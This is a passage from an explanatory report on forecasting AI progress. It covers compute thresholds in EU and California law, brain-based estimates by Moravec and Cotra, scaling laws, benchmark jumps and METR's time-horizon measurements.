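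The EU's law requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary, for example because algorithms improve or hardware becomes more efficient. But lowering the threshold to keep up with better methods would bring many more developers under the law, including small companies and universities.

### Computing spent when a model is used

Developers can also improve results by having a model do more computation each time someone uses it. The model can write thousands of words of reasoning before it answers, or produce many answers and select the best. This computation does not count towards the thresholds, which cover only the computation used to develop the model.

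Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the formula above, just under the EU's threshold. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so a 1,000-token answer from this model requires 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. If the model reasons for 100,000 tokens first, the answer requires about 100 times as much computation, but the model's legal status doesn't change.

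Epoch AI's researchers estimated in 2023 that, for some tasks, using ten to a hundred times as much computing on each answer could make up for training a model with a tenth of the compute. On those tasks, the model in the example might do as well as one trained with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The regulator can't tell this from the training figure, because users may decide how long the model reasons. The cost of the extra computing offers some protection, since somebody has to pay it for every answer, whereas training is a one-off expense, but it offers less when a single answer could do a lot of damage.

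The new training methods make it harder to separate training from use. A reasoning model learns partly by attempting problems, so it runs during training, as AlphaGo Zero did when it played practice games. Developers also use large models to write training data for small ones. The EU's law counts the computing power used to produce such data toward a model's total. California's law counts the original training and later modifications, such as fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but does not mention data written by other models. Two regulators could therefore calculate different totals for the same model.

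### Thresholds as a first filter

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who study AI governance, argued in 2024 that regulators should use training compute to decide which models to examine more closely, and then base any restrictions on what the examination finds. A developer has to arrange the chips in advance, so it knows roughly how much computing a run will take before training begins, when nobody can yet know the finished model's abilities. Compute is also cheap to measure, and a threshold set on it excludes the great majority of developers, who never come near it.

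Governor Newsom of California made the opposing case in 2024, when he vetoed an earlier bill that used a threshold of 10²⁶. He warned that a focus on the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous.

A poorly placed threshold matters less if officials can make exceptions to it. In the EU, a developer can argue that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below it on other evidence, such as test results or the number of users, provided it finds out about the model. California's law has no similar way to add a model. It limits its heaviest duties to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, which protects small companies but could exempt a dangerous model made by one of them.

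The filter argument also relies on training compute predicting ability reasonably well. GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 on many tasks despite using less training compute. If GPT-5 used only a tenth as much as GPT-4.5, it would have been above the EU's threshold but well below the American one.

### Planning public computing capacity

Governments that buy computers for AI research need to forecast the same trends. In its *Compute Roadmap* of July 2025, the UK government said it planned to expand the AI Research Resource, a group of public supercomputers, twentyfold to 420 "AI exaflops" by 2030. It forecast that the UK would need at least six gigawatts of AI data-centre capacity by then.

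A twentyfold increase over five years means doubling about every 14 months, which is faster than Moore's Law. The largest training runs would grow far more, about 3,000-fold over the same period, if they grew fivefold each year. The plan gives researchers more capacity but is not designed to keep up with the leading companies.

The target came from the *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, which the investor Matt Clifford wrote for the government in January 2025. Clifford noted that spending would not have to rise twentyfold because hardware was improving. The plan relies heavily on that improvement. Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol, provides about 21 AI exaflops and cost £225 million. At the same price per exaflop, the additional 399 exaflops would cost about £4.3 billion, but in June 2025 the government announced only £1 billion for the expansion.

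To meet the target with that money, the new machines would need, on average, more than four times Isambard-AI's performance per pound. If price-performance keeps improving by 49% a year, reaching that level will take a little over three and a half years. The government would have to either find more money or buy most of the capacity near the end of the period, while researchers wait.

A rating in AI exaflops also overstates how fast a machine can usually train AI. Isambard-AI's rating is its peak speed for very low-precision arithmetic, which is about four times its ordinary peak for the 16-bit numbers common in AI training. If officials rate the new machines the same way, and the machines run at 40% of their 16-bit peak, the whole resource in 2030 would need about four and a half months to repeat the training of Grok 4.

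## From computing power to what AI can do

Planners at the US nuclear laboratories could calculate how much computing they needed because they knew how many operations a weapon simulation takes. Nobody can do that calculation for writing a legal brief or designing an experiment, so predicting AI's abilities from a forecast of training compute requires another way to estimate how much computing an ability takes. For decades, the usual way was to compare computers with the brain. More recently, researchers have measured how AI models' errors fall as training compute grows.

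### Moore's Law and the brain

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, estimated the brain's computing power from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) sets out his reasoning.

1. The retina detects edges and movements at about a million points in an image, roughly ten times a second.
2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes about a billion instructions a second.
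3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the brain takes about 10¹⁴ instructions a second.

Computers had doubled in capacity every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and about every 12 months in the late 1990s. At that pace, Moravec expected a machine as powerful as the brain to cost about $1,000 in the 2020s. He was about right. NVIDIA's RTX 4090, a graphics card from 2022, runs at up to 83 teraFLOP/s, or 0.83 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, and sold for $1,599 (about $900 in 1998 dollars).

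The hardware was the easier part of the forecast. In 2005 BlueGene/L, one of the nuclear laboratories' machines, passed 10¹⁴ operations a second, Moravec's estimate for the brain, but nobody used it to build a human-like mind. Moravec had expected this, since supercomputers were too valuable for such experiments. He thought AI would improve once researchers could afford fast machines of their own, and he had some evidence that speed helped. Programs running at a million instructions a second could follow a white line, and at 100 million they could follow a road. But his evidence only went up to about 10 billion instructions a second, a ten-thousandth of his estimate for the brain.

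That figure had also changed over the years. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Moravec recalls that his estimate in the 1970s was 10¹² operations a second, based on a rough count of switching in the brain. In the mid-1980s he scaled up from the retina to the whole brain by number of neurons and got 10¹³. Scaling by volume instead gave him 10¹⁴. A hundredfold increase delays the date by about ten years if computing power doubles every 18 months.

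The forecast date also depends on the price of the machine. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) lists Moravec's 1988 forecast as 2010, whereas Moravec remembers 2020 or 2030. The 2010 date was for a supercomputer, and the later one was for a $10,000 computer.

The futurist Ray Kurzweil made a similar forecast in 1999. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per connection per second to get 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, 200 times Moravec's estimate. He expected a $1,000 computer to reach that speed around 2020. NVIDIA's RTX 3080, which cost $699 in 2020, ran at about 30 teraFLOP/s, several hundred times too slow. Kurzweil predicted human-level AI for 2029, as Erdil (2025) recounts in *What AI can currently do is not the story*.

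In 2009, Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, published a forecast on his blog. The hostile post *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI* (Al Fin, 2009) reports that Legg expected human-level AI between 2025 and 2028, with a 90% range from 2018 to 2036. He also expected computers running at 10¹⁸ FLOP/s to be common by 2020. The first official result at that speed came in 2022, and such machines are still rare.

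Legg did not need an exact figure for the brain, because he thought computing power was "unlikely to be the issue anymore" and that the main uncertainty was whether researchers could find the right algorithms. He guessed that learning methods then under development could do the job of the brain's cortex within about ten years. Al Fin replied that human intelligence is not algorithmic, so the search would probably take longer than Legg thought.

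Qureshi (2024), in *Compounding Intelligence*, writes that Legg reached his forecast by combining Moore's Law with the insight that intelligence depends on computing power. This overstates the role of Moore's Law, since most of Legg's argument was about algorithms. Legg has hardly changed his date since. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, he gives even odds that by 2028 an AI agent can do the mental tasks most people typically do. He expects AI to cover the whole range of human thinking three to six years after that.

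### Cotra's biological anchors

A computer as powerful as a brain is of little use until somebody has trained a model to run on it. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, therefore estimated the computing needed for training. She wanted to know when developers could afford to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, a post on the blog of the writer Scott Alexander, summarises her method. In outline, the model works like this:

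1. Estimate the brain's computing power, about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and raise it tenfold in case AI is less efficient.
2. Estimate how much computing it would take to train a model of that size with the methods of 2020.
3. Lower that requirement each year to allow for better algorithms.
4. Project how much computing a dollar will buy and how much a developer will spend on one training run.
5. For each year, work out the probability that a developer can afford the requirement.

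The second step was the most uncertain. Cotra took several "anchors" from biology, each implying a different amount of training, and weighted each one.

| Basis for the amount of training | Weight |
|---|---|
| Computing done by one brain from birth to adulthood | 5% |
| A neural network trained on tasks lasting seconds or minutes | 20% |
| The same, with tasks lasting hours or days | 30% |
| The same, with tasks lasting weeks to years | 15% |
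| The amount of information in the human genome | 10% |
| All computing done by animals' nervous systems during evolution | 10% |

She kept the remaining 10% for the possibility that none of these would be enough. The three neural-network anchors differ because a model learns from each example only after seeing how the task turned out:

training compute = operations per second × seconds per example × number of examples

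If the examples are a thousand times as long, training takes a thousand times as much computing. The anchor based on one human life is much lower, at about 10²⁴ operations, which is what a brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s does in the roughly one billion seconds a 30-year-old has lived. GPT-4 took about 20 times as many operations to train and still could not do everything an adult can, which suggests that its training method was less efficient than a brain's.

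Cotra assumed that the price of computing would halve about every two and a half years and that spending would keep rising until it reached 1% of a large economy's output. Her central date for transformative AI was about 2050. Two years later, in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022), she moved it to about 2040, with a 15% chance by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2050. She had adopted a less demanding definition of transformative AI and had come to think that training on short tasks might be enough, and AI had progressed surprisingly fast. She also mentioned regulation and the enormous investment required as reasons it could take longer.

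### What the model got right and wrong

Looking back at the model in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026), Alexander thinks Cotra was right about most of what people found strange at the time. Progress since 2020 has come largely from bigger training runs, and she was close on both spending and the price of computing. Her largest error was assuming that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year, whereas Epoch AI estimates that their efficiency triples each year, a 200% increase.

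Cotra had taken her rate mainly from one study of image-recognition models, which found much faster progress than 30% a year. She adjusted it downwards, reasoning that researchers can improve faster on a narrow, well-defined test than on a task nobody has yet achieved. Later research suggested instead that methods improve more slowly on easy tasks, where researchers have already found most of the savings. Cotra had written that she spent less time on this part of the model than on any other.

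The error matters because it compounds. Effective compute is the amount of computing multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. Astral Codex Ten describes the gap between GPT-3 and Cotra's requirement as about twelve powers of ten. If effective compute grows at a constant rate, closing the gap takes

years = 12 / log₁₀(yearly growth)

| Yearly growth in effective compute | Years needed | Date, counting from 2020 |
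|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 30 | 2050 |
| 3.6 times | 22 | 2042 |
| 10.7 times | 12 | 2032 |

The last row uses Epoch AI's estimate of actual growth. The other two use competing figures for the growth the forecasters had assumed. Astral Codex Ten gives 3.6, while *Takeoff Speeds Update*, which re-ran researcher Tom Davidson's later version of the model, gives about 2.5. The lower figure fits Cotra's original date better. The mistake about algorithms accounts for between just over half and about three-quarters of the shortfall in growth, depending on which figure is right. With Epoch AI's numbers, Davidson's version gives a date of 2030 instead of 2043.

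Some critics think the method itself was unsound, not just one of its inputs. In 2021, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that people who don't understand how to build a mind can't get useful numbers by comparing computers with biology. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, a reply from 2026, agrees with him. It points out that nematodes, tiny worms, did more than 90% of the computing in the evolution anchor, and it's hard to see what their computing has to do with human intelligence. Averaging several estimates removes random error only if each estimate is reasonable.

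Alexander defends Cotra's forecast by arguing that the extreme anchors cancel out. Keeping only the most plausible anchor, a brain-sized model trained on tasks lasting hours to days, barely changes the date. This supports Cotra's date more than her method, and Alexander concedes that it may have been luck.

The reply also argues that AI progress sped up because developers learned to have models use more computing when answering a question, which Cotra's model left out. Yudkowsky had predicted that new methods would overtake the calculation. Alexander considers this method too small to count, and he is probably right for a gap of twelve powers of ten. The method matters more for forecasts of the next few years.

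The pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist also objected, in effect, that Cotra had assumed Moore's Law would continue and then calculated when it would provide enough computing power. Moore's Law has mattered less than he feared, because most of the growth in computing power so far has come from spending. His better criticism, made in passing, was that the forecast of algorithmic progress relied on a single paper.

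Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, noticed that Cotra had used single values for the growth rates instead of ranges. Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts show how much uncertainty that leaves out. Cotra's model gave less than a 10% chance of transformative AI arriving as early as many forecasters now consider most likely. However, all these verdicts compare her date with newer forecasts. Transformative AI has not arrived, so nobody yet knows how far off her 2050 date was.

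### Scaling laws

Developers have a more direct way to study what extra computing buys. They can train small models, measure how well each one does and extend the trend to a larger model. A language model learns by predicting the next token in a text, and its "loss" measures how wrong those predictions are. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that loss falls smoothly as training compute rises:

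loss ∝ compute^(−0.05)

Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, which is a fall of 11%. A hundred times the compute lowers it by 21%. Asterisk points out that it is difficult to say what an 11% lower loss means for a model's capabilities.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, separated the effect of a model's size from that of its data. With N parameters and D training tokens, their fitted formula is

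loss = 1.69 + 406 / N^0.34 + 411 / D^0.28

No model's loss can go below 1.69, because text is never completely predictable. The other two terms shrink as the model and its training data grow. For GPT-3, the model term is 0.06 and the data term is 0.25, so by this formula GPT-3 was short of data rather than size. The researchers tested the idea with Chinchilla, a model less than half as large as GPT-3 but trained on nearly five times as much text. The formula gives Chinchilla a lower loss, 1.94 instead of 2.00, and it did better than GPT-3 on most of the tests used to compare them.

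According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI fitted a scaling law to models that used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's training compute. Shortly after GPT-4's main training run began, OpenAI used this law to predict the model's final loss accurately. It also forecast how often GPT-4 would solve a set of programming problems, using models with up to a thousandth of the compute, but it left out the hardest problems.

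These forecasts had an advantage over most earlier ones because OpenAI trained the small models itself, using the same methods as for GPT-4, and decided how large GPT-4 would be. Officials who extended Moore's Law had to hope that the industry would behave as it had before. OpenAI still could not predict everything. Larger models had been doing worse on a test called hindsight neglect, which checks whether a model judges a bet by its odds instead of its outcome, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

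### Why a skill can appear suddenly

Suppose an answer requires 30 steps and every step must be correct. If a model gets each step right 90% of the time, and mistakes are independent, the whole answer is correct with a probability of

0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04

so it succeeds 4% of the time. At 99% per step, it succeeds 74% of the time.

| Correct per step | Whole answer correct |
|---|---|
| 80% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 4% |
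| 95% | 21% |
| 97.5% | 47% |
| 99% | 74% |

The error rate per step falls by half or a little more with each row, so the model improves steadily from top to bottom. The right-hand column alone shows almost no progress at first, then a rapid rise. The figures are only an illustration, because real models can check their work and correct mistakes, but the same pattern occurs with any task that allows few errors.

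*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) showed this kind of jump in GPT-3. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters added three-digit numbers correctly less than 1% of the time. The 13-billion-parameter version was right 8% of the time, and the full 175-billion-parameter version was right 80% of the time. The paper warned that developers could predict a model's loss without knowing what it would be able to do.

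In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues collected dozens of such cases. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. For example, on an exam covering many school and professional subjects, models trained with up to about 10²² FLOP did no better than guessing, while those trained with a few times 10²³ did much better.

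Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that sudden jumps in language models' abilities came mostly from how researchers scored the tests. More than 92% of the emergent abilities in one large collection of tests appeared under just two scoring rules, neither of which gives credit for a nearly correct answer. When Schaeffer and his colleagues gave GPT-3 models partial credit in arithmetic based on how many digits were wrong, the improvement became smooth. They could also make abilities seem to appear suddenly in image-recognition models by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

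The two sides disagree less than the titles suggest. Wei and colleagues had already noted that all-or-nothing scoring can hide gradual progress. The jump is also real for anyone who needs the correct answer, because a sum with one wrong digit is still wrong. Schaeffer's result mainly helps forecasters. If they can measure something that improves smoothly, such as the accuracy of each step, they can use it to predict when the all-or-nothing score will rise.

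Researchers have used small models to predict larger models' scores on some tests. In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2025) first predicted a model's loss on the correct answers to a test, then converted that loss into a score. They predicted two larger models' scores on four multiple-choice tests to within two percentage points, using small models that together took about 1% of the larger models' compute.

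Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) were more pessimistic in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*. They re-examined earlier results and found that scores followed a simple scaling law in only 39% of cases. In other cases, the scores jumped, moved erratically or got worse, and a seemingly small change in the experiment could alter the pattern. A developer can test its own models for these problems, but officials who see only published scores usually can't.

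### Test scores that jumped in 2026

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small game-like environments without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. Humans can solve all of them. When ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best AI model scored 0.5%, according to the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3*. In July, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%. On 3 September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%.

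Those figures come from tests that ARC Prize ran on environments it keeps mostly secret. Scores also depend on the harness, the software that connects a model to the test and manages what the model remembers. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports a score of 62.7% with the standard harness, which is the fair score to compare with other models. The same model scored 99.9% on the same day with a second harness that used memory-management features designed by OpenAI. That 37-point difference is larger than the gain from March to July.

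Scores on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI, have risen similarly. In July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, and later solved the one problem that no AI had solved.

The two scores are not quite comparable because Epoch AI published a corrected version, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, with 43 problems, in June 2026, after finding errors in 42% of the problems across all of FrontierMath's tiers. If 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to get right, a score of 5% would have meant solving nearly 9% of the sound ones. The corrections therefore explain very little of the rise.

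### A steadier line through many tests

A single test is a poor basis for a long trend. At first it's too hard to show any difference between models, and a year or two later it's too easy. Epoch AI combines many tests into its Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They give each model a capability C and each test a difficulty D, and choose the values that best fit all the published scores:

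score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

This is the S-shaped curve from earlier, with capability in place of time. The number *a* determines how steeply scores on that test rise with capability. Because many models have scores on several of the same tests, the method can compare a model from 2023 with one from 2026 even if no single test suits both.

The formula also shows how steady progress in capability can produce a jump in test scores. On a test with *a* = 0.3, a model 15 points below the test's difficulty scores 1%. If capability grows by 15 points a year, the best score reaches 50% after one year and 99% after two.

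| Model | Released | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 |

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which used data up to December 2025, estimated that the best score was rising by about 15 points a year. Using data up to September 2026, Epoch AI later estimated a rise of 14 points a year since September 2024. Extending the first rate from GPT-5's score gives about 166 for September 2026, one point below GPT-6 Astra's score. In the same period, AI models went from solving almost none of FrontierMath Tier 4 to solving almost all of it.

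The index can explain the rise in FrontierMath scores if *a* was about 0.4 for that test. ARC-AGI-3 scores rose faster, so *a* would have to be about twice as high. Either ARC-AGI-3 scores are unusually sensitive to general capability, or AI systems also improved at something specific to that kind of test.

Epoch AI found, however, that the best score grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. Extending the earlier rate of about 8 points a year from GPT-4 would have produced a forecast of 153 for September 2026, too low by roughly a year of progress. The growth sped up at about the time developers began training models to reason before answering.

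The ECI is also a statistical scale, which Epoch AI set by assigning round-number scores to two models, so a point on it lacks the fixed meaning of a transistor or a dollar. On any given test, a 15-point rise always multiplies the odds of a correct answer by the same factor, but nobody can say how many points a model needs to do an accountant's job. Companies also choose what to train their models for, and they may prefer the kinds of tasks that appear in tests.

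### How forecasters did

Forecasters have usually underestimated AI test scores. In August 2021, the statistician Jacob Steinhardt commissioned predictions from experienced forecasters for June 2022. They expected the best model to score 12.7% on a set of competition mathematics problems, but it scored 50.3%. On the wide-ranging exam that Wei and colleagues also used, they expected 57.1% and the result was 67.5%. Steinhardt's *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022) also reports one forecast that was too high, for how well image-recognition models would resist being fooled by doctored pictures.

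The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, asked similar questions in a 2022 tournament. AI specialists expected a system to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2030. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records on other questions, expected it by 2035. Two companies' systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. According to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025), the superforecasters had given the actual results of four AI tests an average probability of 9.7%, and the specialists 24.6%. In 2026, the institute wrote in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* that the median expert still seemed to be substantially underestimating progress.

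One likely reason forecasters guess too low is that test scores follow an S-shaped curve. Forecasters are most interested in a test when it is new and models do badly on it, which is also when past scores are least useful for predicting how fast models will improve. People who extend those scores in a straight line will guess too low. But forecasters can be too optimistic about AI. In 1974, Moravec thought an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could produce enough computing for human-level AI in about ten years.

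### Whether to extrapolate present abilities

Qureshi thinks people can extrapolate language models' future abilities with surprising accuracy, because computing and data grow at predictable rates. Alexander makes a more cautious case in Astral Codex Ten. He finds that AI progress has mostly stayed smooth and measurable since 2020, and he treats forecasts as fallible evidence that is still better than none. The ECI's record since 2025 supports both writers on the general pace of progress.

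Ege Erdil, a former Epoch AI researcher, accepts that extrapolating over a few years works for tasks AI can already do fairly well. But he objects that most of AI's future economic value will come from tasks it cannot yet do, for which there is no trend to extend. Erdil gives several examples of people who assumed that future AI would be a better version of the AI they already had. In their influential 2013 study of jobs, Frey and Osborne assumed that computers need a programmer to write rules for every situation. A 2016 table of what AI could do did not mention answering questions, writing programs or mathematics, the abilities that seemed most important nine years later.

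He makes the same complaint about a 2024 estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI will raise economic output by only about 0.7% in ten years. Acemoglu started with the roughly 20% of work, measured by wages, that language models could affect. He assumed that automation would pay for 23% of it, and that costs there would fall by about 15%. By Erdil's arithmetic, this comes to

0.20 × 0.23 × (1/0.85 − 1) ≈ 0.8%

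Erdil thinks this estimate is reasonable for slightly better versions of 2024's models, but not for the AI of 2034, which he expects to do many things those models could not do at all.

For tasks beyond present AI, Erdil returns to the human brain, which shows that about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to run a human-level mind and about 10²⁴ FLOP is enough to train one, given the right learning algorithm. Developers already have that much computing power and, for most tasks, enough data, so they lack only the algorithm. Evolution produced one, and Erdil takes 10⁴⁵ FLOP as an upper limit on the computation that process could have used.

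He guesses that AI developers have so far used between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰ FLOP and will have used 1,000 times as much by 2030. If the amount needed to find the algorithm is equally likely to fall within any power of ten between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁵, this increase of three powers of ten gives a 3 in 15, or 20%, chance of finding it by then. He halves this for possible errors in the model, then suggests that the true figure is significantly above 10% because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computing power.

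Like Cotra's anchors, this calculation depends on an unsupported assumption, in this case that every power of ten is equally likely. If the search needed at most 10³⁶ FLOP, the same method would give 50% instead of 20%. The calculation also doesn't predict which abilities will come first, although Erdil suggests elsewhere in the essay that AI should reach human level sooner in scientific reasoning than in movement and perception, which evolution has had far longer to refine.

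The two methods are useful for different decisions. An official can reasonably use the ECI's trend to estimate how much next year's models will improve at tasks models can already do. If a rule depends on one specific new ability, past scores may give little warning before models gain it. In March 2026, the best score on ARC-AGI-3 was 0.5%, so there was no upward trend to extend, yet a model passed 60% less than six months later.

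## The length of tasks AI can complete, as a new Moore's Law

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models, rates each model by the length of task it can complete. The length of a task is the time a skilled human needs for it. METR uses this measure because most people know what an hour of work is, while a point on the Epoch Capabilities Index has no fixed meaning. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

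In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues reported in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* that the best models' time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. If that continued, AI could do many month-long software tasks within five years. They attributed the growth mainly to models making fewer mistakes and recovering from them better, along with improved reasoning and tool use. In April 2026, The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* compared METR's chart with Moore's Law and reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had competed for the highest score on it.

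### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it publishes its results, describes the method.

1. METR collects tasks, 228 in the version it introduced in January 2026. They take people between a second and more than 20 hours, and most involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. A computer can check every answer.
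2. METR pays skilled professionals to do the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If it has no reliable times for a task, it usually relies on an expert's estimate.
3. Each model attempts each task several times, and METR records every attempt as a pass or a fail.
4. METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the length of the task, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%.
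5. METR plots the horizons on a logarithmic scale against the models' release dates and fits a straight line to the best models of their time.

The curve in step 4 is

success probability = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task and h is the 50% time horizon. When t equals h, the formula gives 1/2. The number β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

A model with a 12-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take people 12 hours, and models usually finish several times faster than people. The chance of success varies from task to task, even among tasks of similar length. METR tested this with GPT-5, whose horizon it then put at about 2 hours 17 minutes, by looking at tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

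| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
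| Claude Mythos Preview | tested in March 2026 | at least 16 hours | |

The first five rows are METR's values from January 2026. In March, METR corrected a mistake that had made all of its fitted curves slightly too shallow. A strong model passes most of the tasks, so its curve crosses 50% near the longest ones, where there is little data to constrain it. A shallower curve crosses later, so the correction lowered recent models' horizons, by up to 20% according to *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026). The last two rows already include the correction. When METR added Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

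### Three doubling times from one chart

The forecast depends heavily on which models the trend line is fitted to. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) gives three doubling times. The table applies each to a starting horizon of 16 hours, and the last column shows how long the horizon would take to reach a working month of 167 hours.

| Models fitted | Doubling time | After one year | After two years | Wait for a month-long task |
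|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 58 hours | 210 hours | 22 months |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 110 hours | 770 hours | 15 months |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 280 hours | 4,800 hours | 10 months |

The highest forecast is about five times the lowest after one year and 23 times after two. After two years, the lowest forecast is for tasks that take about five weeks of full-time work, and the highest is for tasks that take more than two years. METR's 95% range for the middle doubling time, 107 to 161 days, gives forecasts between 77 and 170 hours after one year. The choice of period therefore affects the forecast more than the statistical uncertainty within that period does.

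The fastest line was fitted to only about two years of models, so by Farmer and Lafond's formula the uncertain rate is the main source of error in any forecast longer than that. OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling time for training compute and the steep fall in genome sequencing costs after 2007 also came from short periods of unusually fast progress, and neither lasted. The seven-month line is fitted to a longer record, but that record includes GPT-2 and GPT-3, which METR tested only on older tasks. The line will also be too slow if progress did speed up in 2024.

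The measured rate also depends on the tasks used. The doubling time since 2023 was 165 days with METR's original 170 tasks and 131 days with the new ones. Switching to the new tasks lowered the estimated time horizon of one version of GPT-4 by 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%.

Some doublings may also be easier than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), a statistical re-analysis of 228 tasks and 26 models, found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. GPT-4o, from May 2024, had a horizon of about six minutes, so the 89-day line starts in this easy stretch. This cannot fully explain the fast growth, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already past the easy stretch, and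 the horizon still doubled about every 113 days from there to Opus 4.5.

### Few long tasks and uneven reliability

METR has the least data on the longest tasks, which are the ones planners most want data about. It timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the length of the rest. No task is longer than 30 hours. By METR's analysis, 80% of its estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. Estimates for the longest tasks are more likely to be too high, because some tasks may rank among the longest only because METR overestimated them. A tentative correction for such errors lowers the best models' horizons by about 30%, but METR cannot rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

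METR also tried other reasonable ways to analyse Opus 4.6's results.

| Analysis | Opus 4.6's 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard method | 12 hours |
| All tasks under 15 minutes counted as passed | 9 hours |
| Only tasks that METR has kept private | 7.2 hours |

The second row is odd because giving the model a better record on easy tasks lowers its score. With no failures on short tasks to fit, the curve can be steeper and cross 50% at a shorter task length. Most of the fall in the third row comes from a few public tasks that involve making a program perform as well as possible, which Opus 4.6 does very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on these tasks. All three values are well inside the range of 5 to 66 hours. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) concludes that the apparent acceleration in early 2026 could be a statistical artefact, and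 quotes METR's David Rein calling the measurement "extremely noisy".

A 50% success rate is also far too low for many uses. A reader's comment on Marcus' *Misplaced panic over AI progress* points out that it can be very useful to a programmer who checks each result and keeps the good ones, but disastrous for a company that sends the output straight to customers. METR also publishes 80% horizons, which follow from the same curve:

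80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

If h is 12 hours and β is 0.6, which is roughly right for Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon is about 1.2 hours. The same curve gives a 99% horizon of about 20 seconds, but METR does not publish that figure because measuring it would require many more very short tasks. In reply to this criticism, METR says that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates and that it expects the same at higher levels of reliability. If so, a user who needs 80% reliability can use the same doubling time but has to start from a much shorter horizon.

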